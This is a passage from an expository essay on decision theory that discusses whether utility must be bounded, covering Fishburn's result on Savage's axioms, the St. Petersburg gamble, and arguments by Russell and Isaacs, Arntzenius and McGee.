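### Savage's axioms and the two readings

In 1970 Peter Fishburn showed that Savage's axioms already imply that utility is bounded. By one of these axioms, an agent who finds an act at least as good as every outcome another act could have must find the first act at least as good as the second. If her utilities were unbounded, the St. Petersburg gamble would be better than every outcome, so by this axiom it would be at least as good as every act. But a version of the gamble that pays 4 instead of 2 when the first toss lands heads has to be better than the original, which is a contradiction. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms avoid this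 contradiction as long as they cover only lotteries with finitely many prizes.

On the constructed reading, anyone who accepts Savage's axioms can dismiss the problem, because an agent whose preferences would require unbounded utilities violates the axioms and so has no utility function. One can still dispute the axioms. *Utility need not be bounded*, also on LessWrong, proposes weaker axioms that yield the same utilities as Savage's wherever his apply, but also allow unbounded utilities. It gives acts like the St. Petersburg gamble only second-class status.

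On the literal reading, whether an agent's utilities have a limit is a fact about her that choosing axioms can't change. If every extra century of life is worth as much to her as the last, and there is no limit to how long she could live, her utilities are unbounded. She could still rank gambles as if they were bounded, for example by counting every utility above 1,024 as 1,024. The St. Petersburg gamble would then be worth only 11, and she would no longer swap X for Y after learning that X had yielded 16. But like the agent who averages the square roots of its utilities, she would be maximising the expectation of something other than her own utility. She would also be indifferent between a utility of 2,000 and one of two million. A function that rises ever more slowly towards a limit would avoid such ties, but it still wouldn't be her utility function.

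### What a limit costs

Russell and Isaacs find most arguments that everyone's utilities are bounded, or that rationality requires them to be, weak. It is far from clear that real people have bounded utilities, and even if they do, a theory of rational choice should also cover possible agents who don't. Another argument is that it seems absurd to pay a great deal for a tiny chance of an enormous prize, but this relies on people's intuitions about large numbers, which are unreliable. In one experiment, people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than others would pay to save 2,000. Russell and Isaacs think the principle about infinitely many suppositions provides a much better argument for bounded utilities.

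A limit on utility also has consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to someone, and nothing could raise her utility by more than a million units. She must then prefer a guaranteed dollar to any chance smaller than one in a million of anything else, including a life of any length or the rescue of any number of people. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a Methuselah who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance above zero of living longer, provided the number of extra years was large enough. His preferences seem reasonable, but they require unbounded utility.

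McGee himself found a limit on utility implausible. He argued that, with such a limit, we would have to value a thousand years of happiness beginning at some point in the future less than a Snickers bar today. This assumes that the bar adds the same utility however happy the rest of one's life is, which is not assumed in the Methuselah example.

Russell and Isaacs admit that they find both sides persuasive and don't know what to think. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) takes the puzzles as a reason to re-examine the basic principles that connect probability and value, and defends a decision theory that allows unbounded utility in ethics.
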